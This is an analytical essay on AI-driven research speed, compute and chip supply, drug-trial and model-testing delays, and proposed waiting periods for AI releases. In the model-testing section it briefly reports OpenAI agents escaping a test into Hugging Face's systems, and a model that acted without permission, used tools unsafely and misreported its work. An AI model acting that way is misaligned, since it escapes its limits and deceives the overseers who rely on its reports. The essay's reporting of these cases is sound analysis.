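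A new technique can speed up progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tests may also overstate what AI can do for researchers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's internal data show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap has been growing.

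Anthropic's result is the best evidence that AI is making research faster, and DeepMind's shows that having AI write the code doesn't automatically speed up research. But leading developers were continually adding compute, so their experience can't show whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed set of chips.

### Who gains from scarce experiments

If experiments are hard to replace, cheap AI researchers make experimental compute more valuable, and by the income-share formula most of the gain goes to whoever holds that compute, which for now is a handful of developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Developers that rent their accelerators may have to give the owners part of the gain when their contracts end. Unusually, SpaceX both develops models and rents accelerators to Anthropic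 and Google, so it has to decide whether an accelerator is worth more in its own experiments or in a competitor's.

Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute by copying the leaders' ideas. Even a follower that learned all of a new model's secrets on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leaders continued to advance.

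Fast, reliable tests are valuable for the same reason. They let a company learn more from the same accelerators. Suppose identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2%, and a researcher wants to detect a 1% improvement. For the improvement to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs 32 runs with the change and 32 without. If a better test halves the standard deviation, eight of each are enough, so the better test is worth as much as quadrupling the compute for that experiment. Reliable tests matter even more when AIs do the research, because AIs can produce large numbers of convincing but worthless results, as the false progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the speedrun illustrates.

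Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least where checking is expensive, as with new model designs. A developer that could predict from small runs how a new design would perform at full size would have a large advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute outside its final training runs, so a method that gave it the same information with 10% less compute would have saved about $450 million. Such a method is easier to copy than a data center. A competitor that learned it could save the same percentage but would still need the accelerators for the other 90%.

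## Trials, safety tests and approvals

More accelerators can speed up computer experiments, but researchers running a clinical trial still have to wait to see whether patients recover. Even if AI designs a promising drug in an afternoon, its owner can't sell it until trials have shown that it works and a regulator has agreed. AI developers also increasingly have to wait for tests of their own models, and in late 2026 some of them asked for laws that would lengthen that wait.

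### Processes, queues and rules

Some tests are slow because the thing they measure takes time. A trial that measures two-year survival has to last at least two years. Others are slow because people are waiting for something scarce, such as a laboratory or a qualified reviewer. A rule can also require a wait, for example by forbidding a company to use a new product for 60 days even if it finishes every test on the first day.

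More staff and equipment will shorten a queue, but only the authority that made the rule can shorten a required wait, such as the wait for a data center permit or an export license. To shorten a process, researchers have to find something else to measure that changes sooner. Delays can also overlap. If safety tests take 50 days and happen during a 60-day wait required by law, repealing the requirement saves only ten days.

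### A drug trial, phase by phase

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. The figures below are typical for the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs.

| Stage | Participants | Typical duration | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | Choosing doses to test | Watching volunteers for side effects |
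| Phase 2: first signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Choosing the patients most likely to benefit | Waiting for the drug to work |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Finding patients, analyzing results | Following patients long enough |
| FDA review | None | 8–12 months | Preparing and checking the application | Inspections, questions and the final decision |

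The stages together take roughly three to eight years, not counting the gaps between them.

A hypothetical phase 3 trial needs 1,000 patients and has to follow each of them for a year. The company spends two months on preparation. Its hospitals enroll 50 patients a month, so recruitment takes 20 months. The last patient then needs 12 months of follow-up, and the company spends another two and a half months analyzing and writing up the results, so the trial takes about three years. If AI cuts preparation, analysis and writing to two weeks in total and doubles the rate of recruitment, the trial takes 22.5 months. Even if everything except follow-up were instant, the trial would take 12 months.

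The paperwork in this example is realistic. PhaseV (2026), which sells software for clinical trials, surveyed more than 50 executives at drug companies. About half said preparing a trial's documents took five to eight weeks, and a third said the final analysis and reports took nine to twelve weeks. A typical phase 2 or 3 trial also needed four changes to its plan after approval. AI could probably help with all of this, and some companies say it already does. In a survey for Medidata (2026), another software supplier, 72.9% of companies with more than 18 months' experience of AI reported shorter trials. That figure doesn't show how much time they saved, and Medidata has an interest in a high figure.

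Governments can shorten trials without AI. pharmaphorum's *Clinical trial setup times fall sharply in UK* (2026) reports that setup times fell 35% after the UK reformed its rules for clinical research.

Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a trial's follow-up period. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to observe 200 heart attacks, and 4% of patients have one each year. The company can follow 2,500 patients for two years or 5,000 for one. The larger trial costs more and would miss any side effect that appears only in the second year. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine went from its first volunteers to emergency authorization in under eight months in 2020. This was partly because the companies overlapped the trial phases and enrolled over 40,000 people, and partly because infections were so common that the necessary cases soon appeared. A drug meant to slow dementia over several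 years can't be tested this way.

Researchers can also measure an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, instead of survival. AI might find better early signs, or predict from past data how a patient would have done without the drug. But regulators need evidence that such predictions are reliable, and much of that evidence has to come from trials that ran to the end.

AI may help most by choosing better drugs to test. Regulators approve about one in ten of the drugs that enter phase 1. If AI doubled that share, trials with the same hospitals and patients would lead to twice as many new medicines a year, even though each trial would take just as long.

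### Permission in stages in Utah

A regulator can allow a product for limited use under supervision. In October 2026, Utah began letting Nolla Health's software prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the pilot covers eight creams and gels. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, the software issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

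If reviewers find no serious mistakes in a stage of *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 clean cases the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. Those limits may be good enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly redness or dryness. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* also reports that Nolla had tested the software on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot.

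Utah asks for more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. The company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the software must pass a patient to a human clinician at any sign of mania or suicidal thoughts. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires a physician to approve the first 250 requests in advance. The AI must agree with the physician on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. It must then reach more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which a physician reviews afterward.

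These stages end after a set number of cases, so their length depends on how many requests a service receives. Legion would need 25 weeks to complete both at 50 requests a week, but two and a half weeks at 500. A popular service can therefore gain more freedom sooner, though a harm that takes months to appear could go unnoticed.

The American Medical Association objects to the whole approach. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI shouldn't practice medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards that apply to people. Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. For Nolla's pilot, the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of AI Policy can't waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the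 industry agrees.

### Testing AI models before release

AI developers have no standard period for testing a model before release, but one recent delay gives an idea of how long it can take. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it would expand its safety testing of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The model came out on September 3, so the extra testing took less than four weeks (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI released it in stages, starting with a limited set of organizations.

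Testing can also hold up work inside a company. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, and held back certain larger runs until August 28. A model like Astra now has to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developer intends, before employees can use it.

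A failed test can delay a release for far longer than the test itself takes. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company finds it hard to balance this persistence against staying within the user's limits. More testing staff would have found the problem sooner but wouldn't have solved it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

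Most of these tests run on computers, so AI can speed them up much more than a drug trial. People still have to decide what to test for and whether a result is acceptable. Few people have the experience to do that for the most capable models, so the delay comes more from waiting for them than from running the tests. A company can also shorten testing by lowering its own standards, which is one argument for a legal requirement.

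### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would make developers wait even after their tests are complete. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

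The wait would matter more as progress became faster. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four new models a year and a 60-day wait allows six, even if the rest of the work takes no time. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. A developer that needs a year to build a model would lose little from a 90-day wait, since it could use the older model for the first three months. In a capability explosion, where each model might otherwise appear within weeks of the last, the wait could become the tightest bottleneck. But it wouldn't limit how much each model improved on the last, and developers could keep improving their methods with the models they already had.

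Amodei mainly argues that safety work needs time to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He fears that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has itself postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is a poor measure of how serious the issues were, and the company could have moved the staff without a delay, though its research would probably have suffered.

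Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, rather than slow its arrival as the plan proposes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan's proposals but doubts that the required reports and audits would be effective, because a company could satisfy the letter of the law without taking the risks seriously.

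### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small, specialized models can't. Sacks had earlier compared a proposal for testing before release to the DMV, where American drivers line up for licenses. In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that models would queue for tests and that China would win as a result.

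Fixed compliance costs are a greater burden on small companies. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate of $68 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. But a law could avoid this by covering only the most capable models, and Amodei's proposal is for frontier developers. A startup would then face the cost only when it came close to the leaders and began to threaten their position.

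The argument is weaker against the waiting period, which takes time instead of money and would hold back the leaders most. The effect on competition depends a great deal on which companies the law covers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that takes Sacks's side, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leaders had to wait 60 to 90 days, they could lose up to half or three quarters of that lead with each new model. If everyone had to wait, the leaders would keep their lead and be less likely to be overtaken.

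Townhall also cites, as a warning, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines and didn't approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. But the Board decided whether the public needed another airline, while a safety test checks only whether a product meets a standard. The comparison would be much stronger if an AI regulator could reject a safe model because the market already had enough models, or if it had so few reviewers that newcomers waited years.

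In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks separately objects that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply. Sacks also accuses the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, but Amodei writes in his November essay that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

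### Who earns money from a slow approval

A regulator can control a bottleneck worth billions of dollars and earn almost nothing from it. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, but that money pays for the reviews, and the FDA gets no share of the drug's sales. The US government's 25% share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China is unusual because regulators don't normally take a share of the sales they approve.

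Companies can earn a great deal from an approval, though it's hard to tell how much of that income is due to the approval itself. A new drug usually has a patent, so its owner would face little direct competition even if approval were instant. The prices of the FDA's priority review vouchers are a clearer measure of what a faster review is worth. A company that develops a drug for certain neglected or rare diseases can receive a voucher that cuts the target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six, and it can sell the voucher to another company. Regeneron and Sanofi bought one for $67.5 million in 2014 and used it to get a cholesterol drug approved about a month before a competing one from Amgen. In 2015, AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher. As the FDA issued more of them, the price fell to around $100 million by 2018.

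At these prices, buyers paid between $0.6 million and $2.9 million for each day of faster review. That is toward the lower end of the industry estimates cited by PhaseV, which say a day's delay to a trial costs $0.6 million to $8 million in lost opportunities. Prices fell after 2015 even though each voucher still saved the same four months, as one would expect of scarcity rent. The companies that sold vouchers received the money, although Congress created the vouchers and the FDA controlled the queue.

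There is less evidence that trial sites are earning scarcity rent. Clinical Leader's *The Annual Clinical Trials Roundup 2026 Edition* (2026) finds that companies started 16% fewer clinical trials in 2025 than in 2024, partly because of funding cuts and political upheaval. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), about 22,940 drugs were in development at the start of 2026, and the number had probably been flat for several years. If AI were already producing far more drugs than hospitals could test, trial starts and the number of drugs in development should both be rising. An early surge could be missing from these figures, because large companies often don't disclose a drug until its first human trial. Some specialized sites may also be full while others have room. But a shortage of money or good drug candidates seems more likely than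 a general shortage of places to test them.

Nolla has a permission in Utah that its competitors lack, yet it charges only about $5 a month for its app, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Other companies can apply for a similar agreement, and Utah has already approved pilots for different services. A permission is worth much more when later applicants need years to get one.

Trusted evaluators of AI models could quickly become scarce if a law required them at every leading developer. Anthropic has agreed to an assessment by METR, which has gained influence rather than profit because it is a nonprofit. If demand grew, its staff could probably command higher salaries. But an evaluator that charged developers as much as possible might lose the trust that makes it valuable. Sacks already disputes METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. New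 evaluators would need time to build a reputation, and a government can't speed that up much by paying them more.

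## Estimating how much power and how many chips would be needed

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) estimates that AI data centers worldwide could need 327 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much less, even counting data centers that aren't used for AI. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the agency's November 2026 outlook, puts all the world's data centers at 120 gigawatts today, with another 120 to come by the end of the decade.

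Most of this gap comes from a few assumptions that readers can check with simple arithmetic. An estimate can start from the work the chips must do, from past growth, or from how much the factories can make.

### Starting from the work to be done

If the number of calculations is known, two formulas give the hardware:

Chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time in seconds)

Power = chips × power per chip, including servers, network and cooling

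Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Epoch AI gives the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days in 2024. At full speed, those chips could have done about 10^26 operations in that time. Training took 4 × 10^25, so utilization was about 40%.

Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so it is convenient to count them in H100-equivalents. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

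Dividing the power used by a data center's computing equipment by its capacity in H100-equivalents gives the power needed for each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at OpenAI's Abilene site could draw 824 megawatts in November. Epoch AI had expected the site to match about 1 million H100s by then, which works out to 0.82 kilowatts each. The same calculation gives 0.86 kilowatts at Colossus 2 and nearly 1.3 at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. These figures exclude cooling and electrical losses, for which Epoch AI adds 20% for companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% for others where it has no better information. Adding 40% to 0.85 kilowatts gives about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

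Now suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 2,000 times the size of a recent leading run, in 120 days (10.4 million seconds):

2 × 10^29 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04 × 10^7) = 24 million H100-equivalents

24 million × 1.2 kilowatts = 29 gigawatts

This would take 24 sites like Abilene and more AI computing power than the whole world had at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at just over 15 million H100 equivalents. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

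| Change | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 million | 29 GW |
| Utilization of 30% | 32 million | 39 GW |
| Utilization of 50% | 19 million | 23 GW |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 48 million | 58 GW |
| 270 days instead of 120 | 11 million | 13 GW |
| Four times as much computing per watt | 24 million | 7 GW |
| Cooling and losses of 20% instead of 40% | 24 million | 25 GW |

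The power estimates for individual sites are uncertain too. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure, which would put the base case between 21 and 40 gigawatts.

A longer run needs fewer chips and less power, but the same amount of energy. The base case uses 83 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as Washington state consumes in a year. Stretching the run to nine months spreads that energy over more days.

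In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a run of this size would need only 6 gigawatts. It multiplied the 27 megawatts that Llama's chips needed by 5,000, because the new run would be that many times larger. It then divided by 24, expecting hardware to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long.

The two estimates are consistent, because the 29-gigawatt estimate assumes a shorter run on the chips of 2026 and the 6-gigawatt estimate assumes a long run on the chips of 2030. With real H100s, which Epoch AI puts at 1.7 kilowatts each including cooling, the base case would need 41 gigawatts. A 216-day run, three times as long as Llama's, would reduce that to 23 gigawatts, and hardware that is 4 times as efficient would reduce it to about 6. Efficiency seems to be improving roughly on schedule. Computing equipment needed about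 1.4 kilowatts per H100 in 2024 and needs about 0.85 per H100-equivalent at Abilene and Colossus 2. At that rate, efficiency would improve nearly fourfold over six years.

### A million AI researchers

The same formulas work for running AI systems, though the most uncertain number is then how much calculation each system needs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* assumes 10^14 operations a second for a virtual worker. Patel's interviewer mentions 10^15, which some people estimate for the human brain. At these rates, a million AI researchers working at once would need 10^20 or 10^21 useful operations a second.

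Utilization is also lower than in training. It was 4% in the earlier example of a chip with room for only 20 long conversations. The table still assumes 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which somewhat overstates the power used at low utilization, because a chip draws less while waiting.

| Operations per second for each researcher | 40% utilization | 10% utilization | 4% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
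| 10^14 | 0.15 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 10^15 | 1.5 GW | 6 GW | 15 GW |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest. Counting tokens is one way to narrow the range. The model in the memory example does 200 billion operations per token, so 10^14 operations a second would produce 500 tokens a second, much more than one stream of text usually needs. If each researcher needs the 40 tokens a second that a user got in that example, a chip can run 20 researchers, and a million researchers would need 50,000 chips. Each of those chips is about twice as fast as an H100, so the total power is about 0.12 gigawatts.

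But a model that size may not be good enough to do research, and a researcher who tries several approaches at once needs several streams. If each researcher needs 10^14 operations per second and the chips run at 10% utilization, a million researchers would need 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about three million researchers if it used the power for nothing else. Chan and colleagues similarly estimate that a leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

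The hours the AI systems work and the speed at which they think can change the estimate just as much. AI systems can work all 168 hours of the week, so a million of them running nonstop work as many hours as about four million people. If they also have to think 30 times as fast as people, as in Forethought's simulation, the power needed rises from 0.6 gigawatts to 18. None of these figures includes the chips for the researchers' experiments, which could easily need more compute than the researchers themselves.

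Low utilization matters most when the number of workers is very large. Epoch AI calculates that enough virtual workers to match a tenth of the world's population would need about 10^23 operations a second, and it expects Nvidia's chips alone to provide 2.6 × 10^23 by 2030. But this comparison makes no separate allowance for chips that are waiting for data. At 10% utilization, the workers would need chips with a combined peak speed of about 10^24 operations a second, nearly four times what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

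Outsiders often don't know how many operations a company performs, but they may be able to estimate its power needs from what it earns or spends. In March 2026, Patel reasoned that if Anthropic added $60 billion of revenue over ten months, it would need about $40 billion of compute to serve those customers. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, that is four more gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was close to an annual rate of $40 billion, which at the same price per gigawatt implies about four gigawatts in all. The real figure was probably lower, because some of that money went to expensive short-term contracts.

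### Extending a trend

Trend estimates avoid having to know what the chips will be used for. For training runs, the formula is:

Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (gain in energy efficiency × growth in duration)

The compute of leading training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and training times by about 40% a year. The records for single data centers give an idea of the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power has doubled every 7 months and the record for electrical power every 10 months. That is 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so the amount of computing per watt has grown about 1.43-fold. The formula then gives:

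4.5 ÷ (1.43 × 1.4) = 2.25

This is very close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds when it measures the power of training runs directly. The efficiency figure is approximate because the two records sometimes belonged to different sites. The efficiency of chips alone improved 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

Training times can't grow much beyond nine months. If they stopped growing while training compute kept growing at the same rate, the power needed for a training run would grow 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold. After three years, a run would need about 2.6 times as much power as it would under the old trend.

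Small differences in yearly growth have large effects over several years. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Starting from 160 megawatts in 2025, the power drawn by the largest run would reach 4 gigawatts in 2030 if it grew 1.9-fold a year, and 16 gigawatts if it grew 2.5-fold.

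The estimate also depends on which period's growth rate is used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing power of the leading machines doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while more recent data on data centers show a doubling every seven months. Over four years, computing power would grow 40-fold at the slower rate and 116-fold at the faster one.

For the world's total capacity, only energy efficiency matters, not how long training runs last. The computing power of new chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by the 1.43-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives 1.75, so the electrical power they need should grow by about 75% a year. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents also grew 2.5-fold during 2026, the increase was 22.5 million, which at 1.2 kilowatts each is 27 gigawatts of new AI capacity in one year. This estimate is plausible, since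 Patel expected about 20 gigawatts in the United States alone.

With growth of 75% a year, the world would add 253 gigawatts in 2030, or about 390 if efficiency improved only 1.28-fold a year.

### What the factories could supply

A trend can continue only if manufacturers can make enough chips. Patel's supply estimate starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems: about 55,000 made with a 3-nanometer process, 6,000 made with a 5-nanometer process and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Memory must account for nearly all of the remaining 900,000 or so, at about five passes per wafer.

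Patel assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 tools

He rounds this to 3.5 tools per gigawatt. With about 700 tools in use by 2030, chipmakers could make enough chips for at most 200 gigawatts a year, if they used every tool for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of that supply. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together, the two plans would need about 530 tools, nearly all that chipmakers should have at the end of 2028.

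The speed of 75 wafers an hour is probably the least reliable number in the estimate. ASML rates its current model at 230. Rated speeds assume a fairly small dose of light, and many layers need longer exposures, so 75 may be realistic for some of them. But if the average were 150, a gigawatt would need only 1.7 tools, and 700 tools could supply about 410 gigawatts a year. Patel also ignores improvements in the tools to keep the calculation simple.

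The next table compares the trend with this ceiling. The number of tools is based on ASML's plans up to 2028 and an assumed output of 110 a year after that, which gives slightly more in 2030 than Patel's estimate.

| Year | New AI capacity on trend | Ceiling with all EUV tools making AI chips | Share of the tools that AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 GW | 97 GW | 28% |
| 2027 | 47 GW | 121 GW | 39% |
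| 2028 | 83 GW | 153 GW | 54% |
| 2029 | 145 GW | 184 GW | 79% |
| 2030 | 253 GW | 216 GW | 117% |

The trend passes the ceiling in 2030, but chips would probably run short in 2028 or 2029, because phones, computers and cars need them too, and a tool that arrives in December makes almost none that year. Even if the tools were twice as productive as Patel assumes, the trend would pass the ceiling just under two years later, because it grows much faster than the number of tools.

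Chip and memory production reach their limits sooner. Patel's interviewer guesses that TSMC can process 150,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometer process, or 1.8 million a year. That is enough for 33 gigawatts of Rubin systems if no wafers go to phone makers. Memory is about as limited. Industry estimates cited by TrendForce put the combined capacity of the three large memory makers at roughly 350,000 to 450,000 HBM wafers a month. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for 25 to 32 gigawatts a year. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some of the memory in each gigawatt of systems is ordinary DRAM.

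These two limits are close to the 27 gigawatts that the trend gives for 2026, as expected in a year when both memory and advanced chips were scarce. The trend gives 47 gigawatts for 2027. To reach that, memory makers would have to use about 50% more wafers for HBM within a year, mostly by taking them from other products.

Money might also run out before EUV tools do. Patel estimates that each gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so the 27 gigawatts of 2026 cost about $1.35 trillion, not far from the roughly $1 trillion he thinks the whole supply chain is investing this year. The 253 gigawatts of 2030 would cost almost $13 trillion, roughly 40% of what the US economy produces in a year. Companies could raise that much only if AI were already earning enormous sums or investors were sure it soon would.

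On these numbers, memory and 3-nanometer wafers limit growth until about 2028, and then either money or EUV tools do. Electricity is harder to place in this order because a shortage in Virginia doesn't stop construction in Texas, and because much depends on how many on-site power plants developers build.

### How the forecasts have done so far

Several organizations have published forecasts using these methods, and some can be checked in 2026. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, an early forecast from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 *Situational Awareness*, extrapolates training compute at about threefold growth a year and assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. S&P Global reports the national total from the forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports RAND's forecast for single sites, and Asianet Newsable's *IEA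 Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's latest figure.

| Forecast | Made in | What it covers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 2024 | Largest training cluster | 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028, 100 GW in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Largest training run | About 6 GW in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | All US AI data centers | About 30 GW by 2030 |
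| RAND, in TweakTown | Early 2025 | Training at one location | Up to 1 GW by 2028, 8 GW by 2030 |
| RAND | February 2025 | All AI data centers, worldwide | 68 GW by 2027, 327 GW by 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | Largest training run | 4–16 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, in S&P Global | August 2025 | All US AI data centers | More than 50 GW by 2030 |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | All US AI data centers | Up to 100 GW by 2030 |
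| IEA | April 2026 | Electricity use of all data centers, worldwide | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA, in Asianet Newsable | November 2026 | Electricity use of all data centers, worldwide | 1,000 TWh in 2030 |

Aschenbrenner predicted that the largest cluster in 2026 would draw about 1 gigawatt and have the equivalent of a million H100s, which was almost exactly right. The computing equipment at New Carlisle could draw 1,037 megawatts in November, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent of more than a million H100s. His prediction of 10 gigawatts for 2028 looks much too high for a single site. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts that year. A developer could get closer to 10 gigawatts by training at several sites at once.

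RAND underestimated how quickly single sites would grow. It thought that training might need a gigawatt in one location by 2028, but at least one site had a gigawatt of computing equipment in 2026.

Forecasts for the whole United States have also been too low. In 2024, Epoch AI based its 2030 estimate of 30 gigawatts on the data center growth that utilities and analysts expected, about 15% a year, and subtracted what other uses would need, an approach it called arguably conservative. According to EPRI and Epoch AI, American AI data centers had about 5 gigawatts in August 2025. If the country added about 20 more in 2026, mostly for AI, it has nearly reached the 2030 estimate four years early. Builders bought gas engines and turbines instead of waiting for the utilities.

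The forecasts for the largest training run are harder to judge. They agree fairly well, but they all extrapolate much the same growth in training compute, so they would all be wrong if it slowed. There is some sign that it has slowed. If a leading run took around 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, as Ostrovsky says, training compute would have to grow about 5.4-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, which is faster than the past trend. But 10^26 is a round number, and the largest runs may be several times bigger. Developers also spend most of their research compute on experiments, so their data centers can keep growing even if the final training runs don't.

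The IEA's forecast for data centers' electricity use has hardly changed. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the IEA expected this use to more than double by 2030. It grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% that year, but in April 2026 the IEA expected it only to triple between 2025 and 2030. If it kept growing 50% a year, it would increase more than sevenfold over that period.

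The IEA expects data centers of every kind to add 120 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade, or about 30 a year. AI alone seems to have added close to that in 2026, so the agency is forecasting a sharp slowdown. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency said that shortages of advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment will persist and "moderate our outlook". In effect, the IEA assumes that today's limits on wafers and memory will loosen very little, whereas in the trend calculation they loosen by 75% every year. The result will probably be somewhere between the two, given ASML's plans to expand by 30% a year and the memory makers' new factories.

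### Numbers that don't measure the same thing

Many disagreements about AI's power needs come from comparing figures that measure different things. RAND wrote that AI data centers could need 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2025. TweakTown reported this in a headline as 10 gigawatts needed by 2025, as if it were the total. RAND's forecast for the total that year was 21 gigawatts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

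It is hard to tell whether RAND's forecast of 21 gigawatts was right. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which suggests that the forecast was about twice too high. But that estimate works out to about 0.7 kilowatts each, roughly what an H100 chip draws without its server, network or cooling. With those included, at 1.2 to 1.7 kilowatts each, the total would be 18 to 25 gigawatts, and RAND's forecast would be about right. If the world then added 27 gigawatts in 2026, the 68 gigawatts that RAND predicted for 2027 would also be achievable.

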